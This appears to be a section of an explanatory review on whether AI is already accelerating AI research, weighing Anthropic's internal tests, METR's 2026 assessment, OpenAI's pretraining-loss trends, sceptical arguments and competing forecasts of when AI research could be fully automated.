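The fiftyfold figure comes from a much narrower test. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training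 runs haven't become 52 times as fast. The test closely resembles the small environments Greenblatt describes.

Anthropic also tested a form of research judgement, using 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. But Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher went wrong, and the models won only about 20% of comparisons on 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was already strong. The test is therefore better evidence that newer models have improved than that they choose better than people.

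### Has the whole company become faster?

Faster coding matters less if the models themselves don't improve sooner. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, with the company's permission. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

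The doubling is quite uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show whether open-ended research is going faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. So outsiders can't check how METR treated the cost of large runs.

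Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up is now about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

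The calculation is based on giving labour and experiments equal weight. If progress depends more on experiments, a tenfold gain in labour would not double the pace by itself, so something else must have contributed.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. It compares companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate didn't change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, and neither company has sped up twice.

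METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI only for the more recent period. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains hard to rule out from public evidence.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's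 help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI's help may have kept the index rising at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed. But the October finding came with measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

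### What OpenAI's losses add

Most of these figures are for code or tasks with a fixed score. The pretraining losses that Pachocki published in November measure the base models before any reinforcement learning. To lower them, OpenAI had to choose changes for large runs and get those runs to work, and AI has very few chances to practise either. A faster fall in loss is therefore more relevant to the weak point in Greenblatt's argument than another record on a small task.

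overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

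Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses, meeting in February 2026, and found that the second was 7.1 times as steep as the first. This is surprising because scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly if the method is fixed and computing power grows steadily. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months, instead of about three years at the old rate.

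But the steeper line covers less than a year of models, and the losses don't show how much AI contributed. gw offers an explanation that doesn't require AI labour. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so by early 2026 it had plenty of unused computing power and a backlog of improvements that its researchers had found in the ordinary way. The model known as Spud used those improvements, and OpenAI then trained progressively larger models. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for this, since training runs of three or four months can overlap.

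gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it fits the earlier part of the record well. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, apart from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the fall in loss should slow once it has used the backlog. If AI labour is the main cause, the fall should continue or get faster. Mowshowitz also mentions a third possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

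Even if loss really were falling seven times as fast, AI wouldn't necessarily be improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and noted that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that open models with the same loss have improved about half as fast as the best open models overall.

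The break in OpenAI's losses also doesn't appear in two indices of its models' capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain this difference. METR published the hypothesis in a note that got less review than its usual reports.

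OpenAI's boldest statement about research speed is a prediction by Pachocki, who thinks pretraining could conceivably see many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, as mathematics recently has. Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to these advances.

### The case for slower progress

Some forecasters think the work that these figures measure was never the main obstacle. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued this in 2025 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research. Lambert agreed that AI could get good at lowering loss or making chips run efficiently, but said these weren't what limited progress. Researchers also look through data, develop intuitions and launch risky training runs on little more than a hunch. For example, when his team worked on a model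 called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert called this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by improving a score step by step.

He also didn't expect companies to let AI researchers freely spend billions of dollars' worth of computing power on large runs, because computing power was so scarce. He expected AI and people to do research together for at least a few years.

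Part of Lambert's case is now out of date. He thought pretraining was reaching its limits and that nobody would see an obvious acceleration, but in 2026 the losses of OpenAI's models fell much faster and METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic. His point about data and hunches has held up better, because neither figure shows that AI has learned to do that part of the work.

Greenblatt replied in the comments that *AI 2027* already allowed for messy research. The scenario assumes that people without AI help would need about five years to get from superhuman coders to AI that beats people at all AI research, including work with data. He thought superhuman coders would make research about three times faster, not five times as the scenario assumes. Anthropic answers the objection differently. It argues that ideas like the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from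 scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, each researcher could direct far more of this work than before, even if Claude never develops good research taste.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more recent case for caution in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

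Anthropic's figures seem to contradict the claim about a growing chasm. Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding problems rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, another Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and these problems may be easier to check than open-ended research. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure setting in about two hours. Nobody could have told Claude where to look, but the answer was easy to confirm by changing the setting.

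### Forecasts of automated research

Greenblatt told Patel in August 2026 that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. He thought AI could then make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. In November the AI Futures Project moved to much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given a date between the two in May, when he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

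| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Assumption about checking | Assumption about large runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Full automation | Around 2030 or 2031 | Training on small, checkable tasks carries over fairly well | AI struggles at first, then improves through practice on other tasks |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI alone is worth more than the best human team without AI | During 2027 | None explicit in their summary of methods | None explicit in their summary of methods |
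| Clark | A model fully trains its successor | More than 60% likely by the end of 2028 | None explicit; he points to the trend | None explicit, though the milestone seems to require one |
| Lambert | No independent take-off by AI researchers | For at least a few years from 2025 | Most research has no simple check | Companies won't give AI free use of scarce computing power |

The dates refer to different milestones. Lifland and colleagues ask when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is similar to Forethought's parity, though the human team is stronger, and it could come before full automation. The difference in definitions explains only part of the gap between 2027 and 2031. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, while Greenblatt's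 median for AI that beats people at every job was around 2033.

The main reason for the move to 2027 was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues combined the doubling with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Most of their simple extrapolations then reach the milestone between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One of these assumes that research taste keeps improving linearly at its recent rate. In their more detailed model, the scenarios that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later.

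Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the same forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. Keeping only the scenarios that fit the new figure doesn't show that the model's later predictions are right. Extrapolating research taste has a different weakness. AI models have done much better on experiments with a set score than on open questions, and if their taste on open questions improves more slowly, a straight-line extrapolation will give too early a date.

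METR's assessment surprised Greenblatt too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so his August dates assume a much smaller speedup than METR estimated. Forecasts from earlier in the year had also pointed to the 2030s. In February, Kwa used a simple model to forecast 99% automation around 2032, according to METR's *Notes* page.

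Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a narrower conclusion from the same evidence. He now expects full automation considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A twofold speed-up without a matching acceleration in computing power is evidence against the view that extra labour cannot help at all when chips are scarce. The shortage could still limit progress later, especially if the most valuable new methods work only in larger training runs. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.
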